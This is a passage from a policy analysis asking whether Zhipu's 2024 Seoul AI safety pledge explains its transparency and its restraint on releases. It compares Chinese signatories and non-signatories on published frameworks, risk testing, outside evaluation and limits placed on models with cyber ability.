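Zhipu's survey answers are consistent with the transparency it promised in Seoul, but the pledge may not have caused them. Zhipu probably signed because it wanted international standing, and it could have answered the survey for the same reason.

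The reviewers concluded that Zhipu's grade "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" and not safety leadership by the company. By that explanation, the pledge contributed little to the grade. The institute gave the same explanation for Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### Is the index fair to Chinese companies?

One could object that the index rewards companies for publishing documents in a Western format. American developers publish long safety policies and model reports, while a Chinese developer may send similar information to a regulator in a confidential filing. If a company tests a model and sends the results only to the Cyberspace Administration, the reviewers won't see them and may well give the company an F.

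The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it can't verify what companies claim. To reduce the bias, it gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The three companies that failed in July were American, Chinese and European, so the results don't divide neatly by region.

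Some of the bias probably remains. But it can't explain why Zhipu and Alibaba scored the same, because both work under Chinese rules and it would affect them about equally. It also matters less when judging whether a company kept the Seoul pledge than when judging its safety in general, since filing privately would not fulfil a promise to publish.

The index has a simpler limitation here. Zhipu's F for risk assessment came too early to take account of the cyber tests of GLM-5.3.

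### Signatories and non-signatories compared

More recent evidence comes from the autumn of 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that three companies outside the Seoul commitments had limited their new models. Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4 before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's latest Qwen model also had weaker offensive abilities, and the company kept the model's weights private.

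The table puts these companies beside the three Chinese signatories. "Unclear" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Framework published | Severe-risk tests reported | Outside testing | Release withheld or limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes, May 2024 | No | Cyber only, from August 2026 | Partners before GLM-5.3's weights came out; governments after GLM-5.2's release | GLM-5.3 delayed; GLM-5.4's weights held back |
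| MiniMax | Yes, February 2025 | No | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| 01.ai | Yes, February 2025 | No | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Little or nothing by June 2026 | AISI tested V4-Pro | None known |
| Alibaba | No | No | Little or nothing by June 2026 | Unclear | Cyber ability reduced; weights held back |
| Tencent | No | None known | Unclear | Unclear | Cyber ability reduced |
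| Moonshot | No | None known | Unclear | AISI tested Kimi K3 | Cyber ability reduced |

None of the seven companies is known to have published a framework, whether or not it had promised to. Limits on releases don't match who signed the pledge either, since three of the four companies that have limited a model never signed. Company size doesn't explain the pattern, because Moonshot is a start-up and Alibaba is a giant.

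The best explanation for the limits is probably that Chinese models had become good at hacking just as Beijing began to worry about it. Ding and Anderson connect the three non-signatories' restraint to the proposed export ban, but those companies may also have had their own reasons. Tencent had not signed the Seoul pledge, but its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber ability, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a threshold where they could do harm.

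Zhipu differs from the others mainly in its timing. It delayed GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the proposed ban, and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. This is the best evidence in the table that something besides the export rules influenced Zhipu. That could have been the pledge. Zhipu may also have known what was coming because it had been at the July meeting, though Alibaba had been there too. Or it may have acted first because it was the first of them to have both a model so good at hacking and a plan to publish its weights.

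Seven companies are too few to separate these causes. They face the same regulator, compete for the same customers, and can copy one another within weeks. Zhipu's delay in August may therefore have encouraged the others in the autumn. The companies that signed may also have been more cautious, or more eager for publicity, from the start.

The table also leaves out whatever happened in private. If Zhipu had abandoned a dangerous model in 2025 because of its Seoul pledge and told nobody, its row would look the same.
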